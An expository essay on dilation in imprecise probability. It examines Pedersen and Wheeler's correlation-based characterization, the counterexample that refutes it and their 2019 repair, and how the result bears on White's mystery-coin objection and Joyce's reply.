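# Pedersen and Wheeler's characterization of dilation in imprecise probability

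## What is dilation, and why is it thought to be a problem?

Dilation is a loss of precision that can happen to an agent who describes its uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For example, the agent might start by putting the probability of some event at exactly 1/2. After it learns the result of an experiment and revises its probabilities in the ordinary way, it can place the probability only somewhere between 0 and 1. In dilation every possible result of the experiment has this effect, so the agent can foresee the loss before the experiment takes place.

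Dilation arises in the theory of imprecise probability, which statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use when the evidence seems too thin for exact probabilities. Several philosophers have taken dilation as a reason to give up the theory. In *Demystifying Dilation* (2014), Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler argued that this is a mistake, and that one can characterize dilation entirely by the ways in which events fail to be independent.

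### A fair coin and an unknown one

Suppose an agent has watched a hundred tosses of one coin, about half of them heads, and is confident that the coin is fair. The agent has never seen a second coin tossed and knows nothing about its bias. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a single probability function represents the agent's beliefs. With no reason to favour either side, the agent will probably give heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins. The two beliefs then look identical, even though only the first is based on a good deal of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) follows the philosopher James Joyce in using this example to motivate a richer representation, which gives heads the single value 1/2 for the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the unknown one.

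Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the conditional probabilities already capture the difference between the coins, since one more toss would hardly change the agent's opinion of the first coin but might change its opinion of the second a lot. That is true, but it does not explain why someone would rather bet on the fair coin, since the expected winnings are the same. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example is harder still to reconcile with precise probabilities. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". If they are maximizing expected winnings, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires it to be less probable, so no single probability function can account for both.

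Betting prices also illustrate the idea. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler considers a ticket that pays 100 euros if Germany wins the next World Cup. Wheeler would buy it for up to 10 euros and sell it for 90 or more, but would do neither at prices in between. An agent with precise probabilities has one fair price and is willing to take at least one side of any bet. Statisticians have a more practical motive for using imprecise probabilities, which Gong and Meng, in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, describe as avoiding unwarranted modelling assumptions.

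### The definitions

A *credal set* P is a set of probability functions that represents an agent's uncertainty, and p is any member of P. The *lower probability* of an event A is the smallest value of p(A) across P, and the *upper probability* is the largest. (Strictly, these are the infimum and supremum, since the values may approach a limit without reaching it.) For the World Cup ticket, they are 0.1 and 0.9.

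When the agent learns B, it updates every member of the set by the ordinary rule for conditional probability, p(A given B) = p(A and B)/p(B), and keeps all the results. This is called *conditioning the set*. The lower and upper probabilities of A given B are the smallest and largest of the updated values.

An experiment has a *partition* of possible outcomes, the cells B_1, B_2 and so on, exactly one of which will turn out true. Each cell must have positive lower probability, so that the rule for conditioning works for every p. The partition *dilates* A when, for every cell B_i,

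lower(A given B_i) < lower(A) ≤ upper(A) < upper(A given B_i).

So the old interval lies strictly inside the new one, whichever cell the agent learns. Some writers call this "strict dilation" and use "dilation" alone for weaker cases, in which only one end of the interval has to move.

The interval for A only summarizes the credal set. Two sets can give A the same lower and upper probabilities but differ in how A relates to other events.

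### Two tosses with an unknown connection

The standard example comes from the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, and Pedersen and Wheeler work through it. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the outcome of the second toss may depend on the outcome of the first. The agent is sure that each toss, taken alone, has probability 1/2 of heads, but it doesn't know the direction or strength of the dependence, so it has no idea how often the two outcomes agree. Let H1 and T1 stand for heads and tails on the first toss, and H2 and T2 for heads and tails on the second.

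Let x be p(H1 and H2). Two heads cannot be more probable than heads on one toss, which has probability 1/2, so x is at most 1/2, and it can be as low as 0. The value of x determines the other probabilities, since two tails also has probability x and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/2 − x. The credal set contains one probability function for every x from 0 to 1/2.

Now the agent learns that the second toss landed heads. For each member of the set,

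p(H1 given H2) = x / (1/2) = 2x,

and had the second toss landed tails,

p(H1 given T2) = (1/2 − x) / (1/2) = 1 − 2x.

Five members of the set are enough to show the pattern:

| Second toss compared with the first | x | p(H1) | p(H1 given H2) | p(H1 given T2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Usually opposite | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Unconnected | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
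| Usually the same | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Always the same | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The column for p(H1) is always 1/2, while the last two columns cover the whole range from 0 to 1. If H1 is the event A, and H2 and T2 are the cells B_1 and B_2, the partition dilates A as much as possible, from a single point to complete ignorance.

Each row is unremarkable on its own. Its two conditional values average to 1/2, as they must, and a precise agent with that row's probabilities would learn something about the first toss from the second, except in the middle row. The problem arises when an agent keeps all the rows at once. Heads on the second toss is then conclusive evidence for H1 under one probability function and conclusive evidence against it under another, and tails reverses the two.

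In this example, dilation occurs because the agent does not know whether the second toss tends to match the first or differ from it. Suppose the agent knew that x lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The probability of H1 would still dilate, though only mildly, from 1/2 to the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 after either result. If the agent instead knew that the tosses tend to match, with x between 0.3 and 0.5, the interval would be from 0.6 to 1 after heads and from 0 to 0.4 after tails. These intervals are wide, but neither contains the old value of 1/2, so there is no dilation.

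In a comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), the statistician Constantinos Goutis raised the reasonable question of whether the agent has lost anything. The agent's probability for H1 was exact from the start, but its probability for "H1 and H2" never was. Anyone who looks only at H1 misses that imprecision until the second toss reveals it. On Goutis's view, dilation exposes existing uncertainty without adding any. This seems right as a description of the arithmetic, but it does not settle what the agent should do when someone offers it the result of the second toss.

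### Good's theorem

That offer matters because of a result that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why, if a probability is always relative to some body of evidence, we should prefer the probability based on more evidence. Good considered an agent who has a single probability function, updates by conditioning, and maximizes expected utility. He proved that if the agent can make an observation at no cost before choosing among some options, the expected utility of observing first is never lower than that of choosing at once. It is higher unless one option is best whatever the observation shows. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of the idea to Leonard Savage in 1954, to Hosiasson in 1931, and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

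A bet on a horse shows why the theorem holds, and Ahmed and Salow use a similar bet to explain it in *Don't Look Now*. The agent can bet a dollar at even odds, gaining a dollar if the horse wins and losing one otherwise. It thinks the horse will win with probability 0.6, so the bet is worth 60 − 40 = 20 cents in expectation. Before deciding, it can listen to a tipster for free. The agent thinks the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse will win with probability 0.8 after a forecast of a win and 0.4 after a forecast of a loss. After a forecast of a win, the bet is worth 60 cents. After a forecast of a loss, it is worth minus 20 cents, so the agent won't bet and will get nothing. Listening first is therefore worth half of 60 cents plus half of nothing, or 30 cents, compared with 20 cents for betting without listening.

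The original 20 cents was the average of 60 and minus 20. Listening lets the agent replace the minus 20 with zero, which accounts for the whole gain. The general proof works the same way. Picking the best option for each result and then averaging cannot do worse than picking one option for all of them. The theorem is about what the agent should expect beforehand, so the tip may still mislead in a particular case.

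The agent in the dependent-toss example can face a similar choice. For 40 cents, it can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the first toss landed heads. The expected gain is 10 cents under every p in its credal set. If the agent first learns the outcome of the second toss, the expected gain ranges from minus 40 cents to plus 60 cents, whether that toss landed heads or tails. Suppose the agent buys only when the price is below its lower probability, as on Wheeler's reading of lower probability as a highest buying price. Then it buys the ticket if it does not look at the second toss and refuses it if it does. After receiving free information, the agent turns down a bet that it valued at 10 cents before looking. This raises the odd-sounding question of whether such an agent should pay to avoid free information.

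Savage explained that knowledge cannot hurt because the person is "free to ignore the observation". An agent committed to conditioning its set of probabilities does not have that freedom, because once it has seen the second toss, it must act on its new probabilities.

None of this contradicts Good's theorem, which assumes a single probability function and so a single expected utility for each option. The theorem does not cover an agent with a credal set. But many people valued it because it proved something they thought was obvious, and they expected that to hold more widely. The principle at stake, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld state it, is that an agent should not accept a gamble before an experiment if it would turn the gamble down after every possible result, even with a small fixed bonus added. The ticket example violates this principle, and they show that dilation always does. They did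 not treat the matter as closed, and they note in their paper that Wasserman found such failures unacceptable.

How bad the failure is also depends on what the credal set represents. Wasserman and Seidenfeld borrow a distinction from the philosopher Isaac Levi. On one reading, the agent has, or ideally would have, a single probability function, and the set reflects how incompletely anyone has specified it. Dilation is then a temporary problem, since more careful questioning would shrink the set. On the other reading, the set completely describes the agent's beliefs, so further questioning can't shrink it and the agent has to accept dilation.

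### Early history and two camps

Levi and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld noticed the conflict soon after Good's note appeared and wrote to him with an example. Good, who had also been an early advocate of imprecise probabilities, replied in a 1974 paper called *A little learning can be dangerous*. Walley published his example of dependent tosses in 1991. In 1993, Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation, which tied it to departures from independence. By then, dilation had already turned up in applied work. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention a study of expert systems in which Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann noticed dilation and suggested not gathering the information that caused it.

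Pedersen and Wheeler sort the critics into two camps. The conservatives think dilation refutes imprecise probability. They hold that new information should either reduce ignorance or be irrelevant and change nothing, so a theory on which it predictably increases ignorance must be mistaken. They would go back to single numbers. Roger White, whose 2010 coin puzzle got philosophers debating dilation, would do this through the principle of indifference, which spreads probability equally over possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Jon Williamson would choose the function with maximum entropy, roughly the least committal one that fits what the agent knows. In the dependent-toss example, maximum entropy selects x = 1/4, the middle row of the table, and dilation disappears. But the middle row describes two unconnected tosses, so the remedy gets its precision by adding an assumption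 for which the agent had no evidence.

The other camp accepts imprecision but objects to the updating. They would drop the rule that an agent must use all its free evidence, and have it update selectively instead. Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability always uses the most precise estimate available, which rules out dilation in the strict sense. But this conflicts with Bayesian conditioning, and Levi and Kyburg argued over the conflict in the 1970s. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 that the agent first calculate whether updating a given hypothesis on a given piece of evidence is beneficial in expectation. That calculation requires probabilities about probabilities, and Pedersen and Wheeler point out that it is unclear how to interpret them.

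Both camps assume that dilation is a defect that needs fixing. Pedersen and Wheeler think both have overlooked that dilation can occur only if the agent's evidence leaves open some interaction between the event and the experiment. Walley's example clearly meets this condition, since the agent is told that the second toss may depend on the first. In the cases that have alarmed philosophers most, the event and the experiment seem unrelated.

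## Does dilation come down to departures from independence?

In 2014, Pedersen and Wheeler claimed that a partition dilates an event exactly when members of the credal set correlate the event with the partition's cells in a certain pattern. Dilation does require this pattern, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman had proved most of that in 1993. But the pattern does not always produce dilation, though it does when the agent starts with an exact probability for the event.

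### Correlation and the surface of independence

A simple ratio measures how far two events are from being independent under a single probability function p:

S_p(A, B) = p(A and B) / (p(A)p(B)).

The ratio also equals p(A given B)/p(A), so it is the factor by which learning B multiplies the probability of A. The events are stochastically independent when the ratio is 1, positively correlated when it is above 1, and negatively correlated when it is below 1. If A is positively correlated with B under p, it is negatively correlated with not-B, because p(A) is a weighted average of p(A given B) and p(A given not-B).

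Different members of a credal set can give different ratios. With the dependent tosses, the ratio for H1 and H2 is x/(1/4) = 4x, which ranges from 0 to 2 across the set. The members with a ratio of exactly 1 make up the *surface of independence*. In that example, the only such member is the function with x = 1/4, but in larger sets these members can form an actual surface. If nothing restricts the probabilities of two events, the possible functions fill a tetrahedron, with a corner for each of the four combinations of outcomes, and the independent ones form a saddle-shaped surface inside it.

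### What Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved

Suppose a partition dilates A, and take any cell B_i. Let p be a member of the set that attains the lower bound on A given B_i. Then

p(A given B_i) = lower(A given B_i) < lower(A) ≤ p(A).

The strict inequality is part of the definition of dilation, and the last step holds because no member's probability for A is below the lower probability of A. So A and B_i are negatively correlated under p. By the same argument, they are positively correlated under any member that attains the upper bound.

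Seidenfeld and Wasserman also proved that if the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, the surface of independence must cut through it. As one gradually mixes a positively correlated member into a negatively correlated one, the ratio moves continuously from below 1 to above 1, so some mixture has a ratio of exactly 1. Dilation in a convex set requires this member, under which the events are independent, because the agent has to be unsure of the direction of the dependence, and independence lies between the two directions.

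Complete stochastic independence therefore rules out dilation. If every p in the set makes A independent of B_i, then p(A given B_i) = p(A) for every p, and learning B_i changes neither bound on the probability of A. Nobody disputes this part of the result. But dependence does not guarantee dilation. For example, there was none when the agent knew that the two tosses tended to match.

*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) applies the idea to medical tests of uncertain accuracy. A test is uninformative when its true-positive and true-negative rates add up to 1, as they would if its results were random. The paper proves that a test dilates every range of prior probabilities exactly when the possible rates include a pair that adds up to 1 and a pair that does not. This is a weaker sense of dilation, in which the new range only has to contain the old one and something more. An exact prior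 probability dilates strictly only if a doctor leaves open the possibility that a positive result is evidence *against* the disease.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman's sufficient condition concerns the members that attain the bounds on A before the experiment. Suppose that for every cell B_i, some member with p(A) = lower(A) correlates A negatively with B_i, and some member with p(A) = upper(A) correlates A positively with it. Then the partition dilates A. For the lower bound, the proof is one line:

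lower(A given B_i) ≤ p(A given B_i) < p(A) = lower(A).

This condition is stronger than dilation requires. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, give an example with two probability functions, which assign A probabilities of 0.31 and 0.21. The probability of A ranges from about 0.03 to 0.33 given E, and from about 0.03 to 0.48 given not-E, so the partition into E and not-E dilates A. But only one function attains the lower bound of 0.21, and it cannot correlate A negatively with both E and not-E.

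The necessary and sufficient conditions coincide when A starts with an exact probability, because every member of the set then attains both bounds on A. A partition then dilates A if and only if, for each cell, the set contains a member that correlates A negatively with the cell and another that correlates it positively. If the partition has only two cells, one member on each side of the surface of independence is enough. That is why the first toss dilated when x lay between 0.2 and 0.3 but not when x lay between 0.3 and 0.5.

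### The 2014 characterization

Pedersen and Wheeler wanted one condition to replace what they called a "hodgepodge" of earlier results, so they considered the members *near* each conditional bound as well as those that attain it. For a radius ε > 0, the *lower neighbourhood* of A given B_i contains every p for which p(A given B_i) is within ε of lower(A given B_i). The *upper neighbourhood* contains those within ε of the upper bound.

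Their Proposition 5.1 concerns credal sets that are convex and closed, which means that they include their own limit points. It states that a partition dilates A if and only if every cell B_i has a radius ε_i > 0 such that

- S_p(A, B_i) < 1 for every p in the lower neighbourhood, and
- S_p(A, B_i) > 1 for every p in the upper neighbourhood.

One corollary extends this to arbitrary credal sets by adding any missing mixtures and limit points. Another uses a single radius for all cells when the partition is finite.

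Dilation does imply this condition, and Nielsen and Stewart (2021) give a short proof in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*. If ε_i is smaller than the gap between lower(A given B_i) and lower(A), then every p in the lower neighbourhood has p(A given B_i) < lower(A) ≤ p(A), so A and B_i are negatively correlated under p. The same argument applies to the upper neighbourhood with the inequalities reversed.

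Pedersen and Wheeler had reason to doubt the converse. Over a closed set, p(A given B_i) and the ratio both vary continuously, so if every member that attains the lower bound has a ratio below 1, every member close enough to the bound does too. For closed sets, the neighbourhood condition is therefore equivalent to Seidenfeld and Wasserman's necessary condition on the members that attain the bounds. Pedersen and Wheeler had noted a few pages earlier that this condition is not sufficient.

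### A counterexample with four states

Nielsen and Stewart's counterexample uses two probability functions, p0 and p1, and all their mixtures. There are four states, which result from combining an event A with a partition into E1 and E2:

| State | p0 | p1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and E1 | 1/8 | 5/24 |
| A and E2 | 1/2 | 1/24 |
| not-A and E1 | 1/3 | 1/24 |
| not-A and E2 | 1/24 | 17/24 |

The probabilities and ratios that matter follow from these:

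| Quantity | Under p0 | Under p1 |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 5/8 = 0.625 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| p(A given E1) | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| p(A given E2) | 12/13 ≈ 0.92 | 1/18 ≈ 0.06 |
| S_p(A, E1) | 0.44 | 3.33 |
| S_p(A, E2) | 1.48 | 0.22 |

Each of the three probabilities moves in only one direction as the mixture shifts from p0 to p1, so the two columns give the bounds for the whole set.

The correlation condition holds. For E1, p0 attains the lower bound with a ratio below 1, and p1 attains the upper bound with a ratio above 1. For E2, p1 attains the lower bound and p0 the upper, again with ratios below and above 1 respectively. As the weight on p1 increases from 0 to 1, the correlations change sign only once, at about 0.46, so the members near each bound have the same kind of correlation as the member that attains it.

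Yet the partition does not dilate A, because the lower probability of A rises from 1/4 to 3/11 after E1. Learning E1 cuts the probability of A under p0 by more than half, but that probability starts so high that it stays above 1/4, A's initial probability under p1. Negative correlation means that a function's own probability for A goes down, but for dilation it must also fall below the lowest of any member's probabilities for A before the experiment.

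### Where the proof goes wrong

To prove that the correlation condition implies dilation, Pedersen and Wheeler suppose that dilation fails because lower(A given B_i) is at least lower(A) for some cell B_i. They then need a probability function p that violates the correlation condition, which means that p(A given B_i) is close to lower(A given B_i) and p does not correlate A negatively with B_i. In two of their three cases, they instead choose p by its unconditional probability p(A). For instance, when lower(A given B_i) lies strictly between lower(A) and upper(A), they choose p so that p(A) is just below lower(A given B_i). This p correlates A positively with B_i, but p(A given B_i) need not be close to lower(A given B_i), so p need not belong to the lower neighbourhood.

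In the counterexample, the lower bound on A given E1 is 3/11. The mixture with p(A) = 3/11 gives p1 a weight of 31/33. Under that mixture, p(A given E1) is 161/208, or about 0.77, which is far from 3/11 and close to the top of the interval.

When Nielsen and Stewart raised the problem, Pedersen and Wheeler replied that the 2014 wording was not explicit enough. The proposition says that each radius "may" be chosen in a particular way, and they said that this ought to read "should". *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* (2015) had already included the requirement in the theorem, where no radius can exceed the distance from the conditional bound to the nearest member that lacks the required correlation. Nielsen and Stewart show that their four-state example refutes this version too. All the distances in the example are positive, so small enough radii still exist.

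### A measure that reports dilation where there is none

The 2014 paper also proposed a measure of dilation, which fails for the same reason. For each cell, it adds two distances. The first runs from the lower conditional bound up to the nearest member that does not correlate A negatively with the cell, and the second runs from the upper conditional bound down to the nearest member that does not correlate A positively with it. The measure equals the largest of these sums if both distances are positive for every cell and the surface of independence runs through the set, and 0 otherwise. Pedersen and Wheeler stated that this measure is zero if and only if there is no dilation.

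In Nielsen and Stewart's example, both distances for a cell end at the same function, the mixture under which A and the cell are independent, so their sum is the width of the conditional interval. This width is 5/6 − 3/11 ≈ 0.56 for E1 and 12/13 − 1/18 = 203/234 ≈ 0.87 for E2. The surface of independence runs through the set, so the factor is 1 and the measured dilation is 0.87.

Pedersen and Wheeler proposed their measure as an improvement on one by Timothy Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, which is the smallest increase in the interval's width across the cells. They objected that the older measure can be positive without dilation. That happens in this example, where the older measure is about 0.19, but their own measure is also positive and has a larger error.

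### The 2019 repair

Nielsen and Stewart sent their example to Pedersen and Wheeler, who published it with a correction before the critics' own article had appeared in a journal issue. Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, replace p(A) in the ratio with a bound for the whole credal set. The members of the lower neighbourhood must now satisfy

p(A and B_i) / (lower(A)p(B_i)) < 1,

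and those of the upper neighbourhood must satisfy

p(A and B_i) / (upper(A)p(B_i)) > 1.

The condition now fails in the counterexample, as it should, because the new lower ratio for p0 and E1 is (3/11)/(1/4) = 12/11, which is above 1.

But the repaired theorem comes close to restating the definition of dilation. Since p(A and B_i)/p(B_i) is just p(A given B_i), the two inequalities rearrange to

p(A given B_i) < lower(A) and p(A given B_i) > upper(A).

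The first inequality has to hold for every member sufficiently near the lower conditional bound. A suitable radius exists exactly when lower(A given B_i) < lower(A), which is half of the definition of dilation, and the second inequality gives the other half. The new ratios also no longer measure correlation within each p, because they compare one member's conditional probability with a bound that may come from a different member. Pedersen and Wheeler still describe the result as a characterization "in terms of positive and negative covariation", which seems generous. If A has an exact probability before conditioning, then p(A), lower(A) and upper(A) are equal, so the old and new ratios agree and the 2014 condition is correct.

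The 2019 theorem also has a technical slip. It uses a single radius for all the cells, which the proof takes to be the smallest gap between an old bound and a new one. This works for a finite partition, but in an infinite one the gaps can shrink towards zero, leaving no positive radius that suits every cell. Allowing each cell its own radius, as in 2014, fixes this.

Another way to write the requirement keeps correlation in view. If p attains the lower bound on A given B_i, that bound lies below lower(A) exactly when

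S_p(A, B_i) < lower(A)/p(A).

So the correlation must be strong enough to make up for the distance between p(A) and the lower bound on A. For p0 and E1, the ratio has to be below (1/4)/(5/8) = 0.40, but it is 0.44. Wasserman and Seidenfeld's 1994 condition for two-cell partitions is a comparison of this kind. In 2015, Pedersen and Wheeler called it "periphrastic" and presented their own theorem as more general, but the older condition is correct. Nielsen and Stewart, who credit an anonymous referee with the point, explain that the theorem's faulty proof in effect treats only the case where the same p attains both lower(A) and lower(A given B_i). In that case, the threshold is exactly 1.

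### How serious was the mistake?

Nielsen and Stewart call the characterizations "false", while Pedersen and Wheeler write of an "extremal counterexample" and a "minor repair". All the relevant inequalities in the example are strict and would still hold after small changes to the probabilities, so the example is not extremal in the sense of depending on exact numbers.

Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the repair is minor because the old condition did detect dilation and only failed to determine its direction. They observe that in the counterexample, the partition {A, not-A} dilates E1. The probability of E1 is initially between 1/4 and 11/24, but it is between 1/5 and 5/6 given A, and between 1/18 and 8/9 given not-A. (The paper prints 1/8 in place of 1/18, which does not affect the conclusion.) On this view, the mistake was to use correlation, a symmetric measure, for a relation that can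 hold in only one direction.

That explanation fits the four-state example but not every case. Consider the mixtures of these two functions, p and q:

| State | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| A and not-B | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| not-A and B | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| not-A and not-B | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The probability of A starts between 0.4 and 0.6. It lies between 0.25 and 0.7 given B, and between 0.45 and 0.5 given not-B. The 2014 correlation condition holds at all four conditional bounds, but learning not-B narrows the interval for A, so {B, not-B} does not dilate A. The table is symmetric in A and B, so {A, not-A} does not dilate B either. The condition can therefore hold without dilation in either direction.

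Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) explain why. They studied sets formed by mixing two functions whose covariances, p(A and B) − p(A)p(B), have the same size but opposite signs. If the function that gives A the lower probability also correlates A negatively with B, dilation occurs only if the size of the covariance exceeds the difference between the two probabilities of A, multiplied by the larger of the two probabilities of not-B. In the table above, the size of the covariance is 0.06, which is below the threshold of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. They say informally that uncertainty about the dependence has to be large relative to uncertainty about A.

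Even a correct characterization of dilation would describe only one way a credal set can spread out. Stewart and Nielsen define another, *distention*, in which the largest disagreement between any two members about any event increases whichever cell the agent learns. They prove that dilation and distention can each occur without the other, so an agent can become less certain about one event while its credal set as a whole is no more spread out than before.

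## Does the result answer the coin objection to imprecise credences?

The best-known objection to imprecise credences (a credence is a degree of belief) comes from a case in which the event and the experiment seem unrelated. The theorems about dilation show that the two are dependent, which supports a reply by James Joyce. Pedersen and Wheeler go further and argue that the agent in this case does not have to dilate, but that argument fails.

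### The mystery coin

Someone tosses two coins independently. The agent knows that the first coin is fair but knows nothing about the bias of the second, the mystery coin, except that one side is heads and the other tails. The agent learns only whether the two outcomes match. Let b be the mystery coin's probability of heads. The credal set contains one probability function for every b strictly between 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows what to expect from 1,000 repetitions if b is 0.2.

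| Fair coin | Mystery coin | Announcement | Probability | Expected count if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Match | b/2 | 100 |
| Heads | Tails | Split | (1 − b)/2 | 400 |
| Tails | Heads | Split | b/2 | 100 |
| Tails | Tails | Match | (1 − b)/2 | 400 |

Whatever b is, the probability of a match is b/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2. So for each member of the set,

p(H1 given match) = (b/2) / (1/2) = b,

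and p(H1 given split) = 1 − b. Since b could be almost anything, the agent's probability for heads on the fair coin spreads from exactly 1/2 to nearly the whole unit interval, and it does so after either announcement. The agent's opinion of the mystery coin stays where it was, because p(H2 given match) is also b.

Roger White's original puzzle has only one coin. Someone paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes a proposition on one side and its negation on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. The agent has no idea whether the proposition is true, and it watches the coin land with the proposition facing up. Here the proposition plays the part of the mystery coin. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* (2012), sets out White's argument as five claims that cannot all be true. For two coins, they are:

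- Before the announcement, the agent has an imprecise credence in heads on the mystery coin.
- Before the announcement, its credence in heads on the fair coin is 1/2.
- After hearing "match", it has the same credence in heads on both coins.
- The announcement does not change its credence about the mystery coin.
- The announcement does not change its credence about the fair coin.

An agent should set its credence equal to a known chance, and if it knows that two coins landed the same way, it can hardly give heads a different probability for each. It would be odd if learning that the coins matched made the agent better informed about the mystery coin, and White thinks it would be just as odd if this changed the agent's credence about a coin it knows to be fair. The only claim left to reject is that the agent's credence about the mystery coin should be imprecise, so the agent should have started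 with 1/2 for both coins.

### Joyce's reply

Joyce denies that the announcement is irrelevant to the fair coin. When b is 0.2, about 500 of the 1,000 repetitions end in a match, and the fair coin lands heads in only about 100 of those. An agent that knew this bias would reasonably lower its probability for H1 to 0.2 on hearing "match". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the announcement is irrelevant to H1 only if b is exactly 1/2. An agent that ignores the announcement therefore acts as if it knew the mystery coin was fair, which it has no evidence for.

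The theorems give the same answer as Joyce. The ratio that measures dependence between H1 and a match is (b/2)/(1/4) = 2b, so the two are negatively correlated when b is below 1/2 and positively correlated when it is above. Because H1 starts with an exact probability, the flaw in the 2014 theorem makes no difference here, and dilation occurs if the set contains probability functions of both kinds. The first toss and the announcement are dependent, even though the two tosses are independent.

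There is another reason to distrust intuition about this case. Hart and Titelbaum, in *Intuitive Dilation?* (2015), point out that learning an "if and only if" statement has surprising effects even when the credences are precise. Suppose two independent events have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and an agent learns that either both happened or neither did. Both probabilities rise to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or about 0.93, though one might expect them to meet somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. This helps explain why the announcement can seem irrelevant when it isn't. It doesn't explain dilation in general, since the agent in the dependent-toss example learns only how the second toss landed.

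### Three kinds of independence

Pedersen and Wheeler think Joyce accepts dilation too readily, because "independent" can mean several things when an agent has a credal set. They distinguish three notions:

- B is *epistemically irrelevant* to A if learning whether B occurred leaves the lower and upper probabilities of A unchanged.
- A and B are *epistemically independent* if each is epistemically irrelevant to the other.
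- A and B are *completely stochastically independent*, as before, if they are independent under every p in the set.

Complete stochastic independence implies epistemic independence, which implies epistemic irrelevance. The three notions are equivalent for a single probability function, but not always for a credal set.

Pedersen and Wheeler illustrate this with a coin thick enough to land on its edge. It lands black side up with probability 0.3, white side up with probability 0.3, and on its edge with probability 0.4. An announcer reports a colour after each of two tosses, but when the coin lands on its edge, the announcer picks the colour for reasons unknown to the agent. The probability that the second report is "black" is between 0.3 and 0.7, both before and after the agent hears the first report. The same holds for the first report given the second, so the reports are epistemically independent.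 But the announcer may be repeating the first colour whenever the second toss lands on its edge. The second report would then be "black" with probability 0.7 after "black" and only 0.3 after "white", so the reports are correlated under at least one member of the credal set.

### Are White and Joyce each half right?

Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation *proper* if the credal set correctly encodes what the agent knows about how the events interact, and *improper* if it does not. They hold that an agent that knows one event is epistemically irrelevant to another should build this into its credal set, and that this knowledge should override the loss of precision. They count the dependent-toss example as a reasonable case of dilation. For the mystery coin, they think Joyce is right that the first toss and the announcement are dependent, and White is right that the announcement is irrelevant to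 the agent's estimate of the first toss. White wrongly assumed that irrelevance is symmetric and requires stochastic independence, and Joyce wrongly supposed that the agent must dilate under the theory.

So they would have the agent keep H1 at 1/2 when it hears "match". But if the agent instead learned that the first coin landed heads, its probability for a match would spread from 1/2 to nearly the whole unit interval. No single credal set can produce both results by conditioning. Since H1 and a match each have probability 1/2 under every p, Bayes' theorem gives

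p(H1 given match) = p(match given H1) × p(H1) / p(match) = p(match given H1).

If one of these stays at 1/2 for every member of the set, so does the other.

The appeal to different kinds of independence doesn't help, because irrelevance to an event with an exact probability always amounts to complete stochastic independence. If every member of the set gives A the same probability, and learning B leaves both bounds on A at that number, then every member has p(A given B) = p(A). This doesn't apply to the reports about the thick coin, but only because the probability of "black" is imprecise from the start. Pedersen and Wheeler are right that White's step from irrelevance to independence is invalid in general, but it is valid for a coin the agent knows is fair.

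Pedersen and Wheeler get their two results from two different sets of probability functions. They use the first set to work out how the announcement affects the first toss, and admit only functions on which the probability of H1 is 1/2 given a match and 1/2 given a split. This forces b to be 1/2, which was White's conclusion. They let b vary again to work out how the first toss affects the announcement, and acknowledge that this requires a different construction. They say they are less interested in defending this as the correct model than in showing that imprecise probabilities are flexible enough to encode both intuitions. But an agent that changes sets according to the question is no longer conditioning one credal set. Changing sets in this way is close to the selective updating that Pedersen and Wheeler criticize in others.

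Their different verdicts on the two coin examples are also hard to defend. With the dependent tosses, H1 and H2 each have probability 1/2, and their joint probability x can be anything from 0 to 1/2. With the mystery coin, H1 and a match each have probability 1/2, and their joint probability is b/2. Apart from the two extreme members, which the mystery-coin example leaves out, these are the same set of probability functions with different labels. Pedersen and Wheeler rightly say that the uncertainty comes from an unknown interaction in the first example and an unknown bias in the second, but conditioning depends only on the probabilities. If the agent should dilate in one example and not in the other, the reason must be something its credal set does not represent.

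Pedersen and Wheeler describe a variant in which the announcement is completely stochastically independent of both tosses. Dilation then disappears, but, as they note, the announcement is no longer a reliable report of whether the coins match, so the variant is not White's case.

### The betting argument

Pedersen and Wheeler also ask whether an agent would lose money by leaving its probability for H1 at 1/2. They answer with a betting game they credit to the philosopher Clark Glymour. An opponent chooses the mystery coin's chance of heads, b, and keeps it fixed over many rounds. Whenever the two coins match, the agent guesses how the fair coin landed, winning a euro if it is right and losing one if it is wrong. If it always guesses heads, its average gain per match is b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1 euros, which is a loss of 60 cents when b is 0.2. If it instead chooses its guess by flipping another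 fair coin, it is right half the time whatever b is, so it breaks even on average. They conclude that the announcement is practically as well as epistemically irrelevant.

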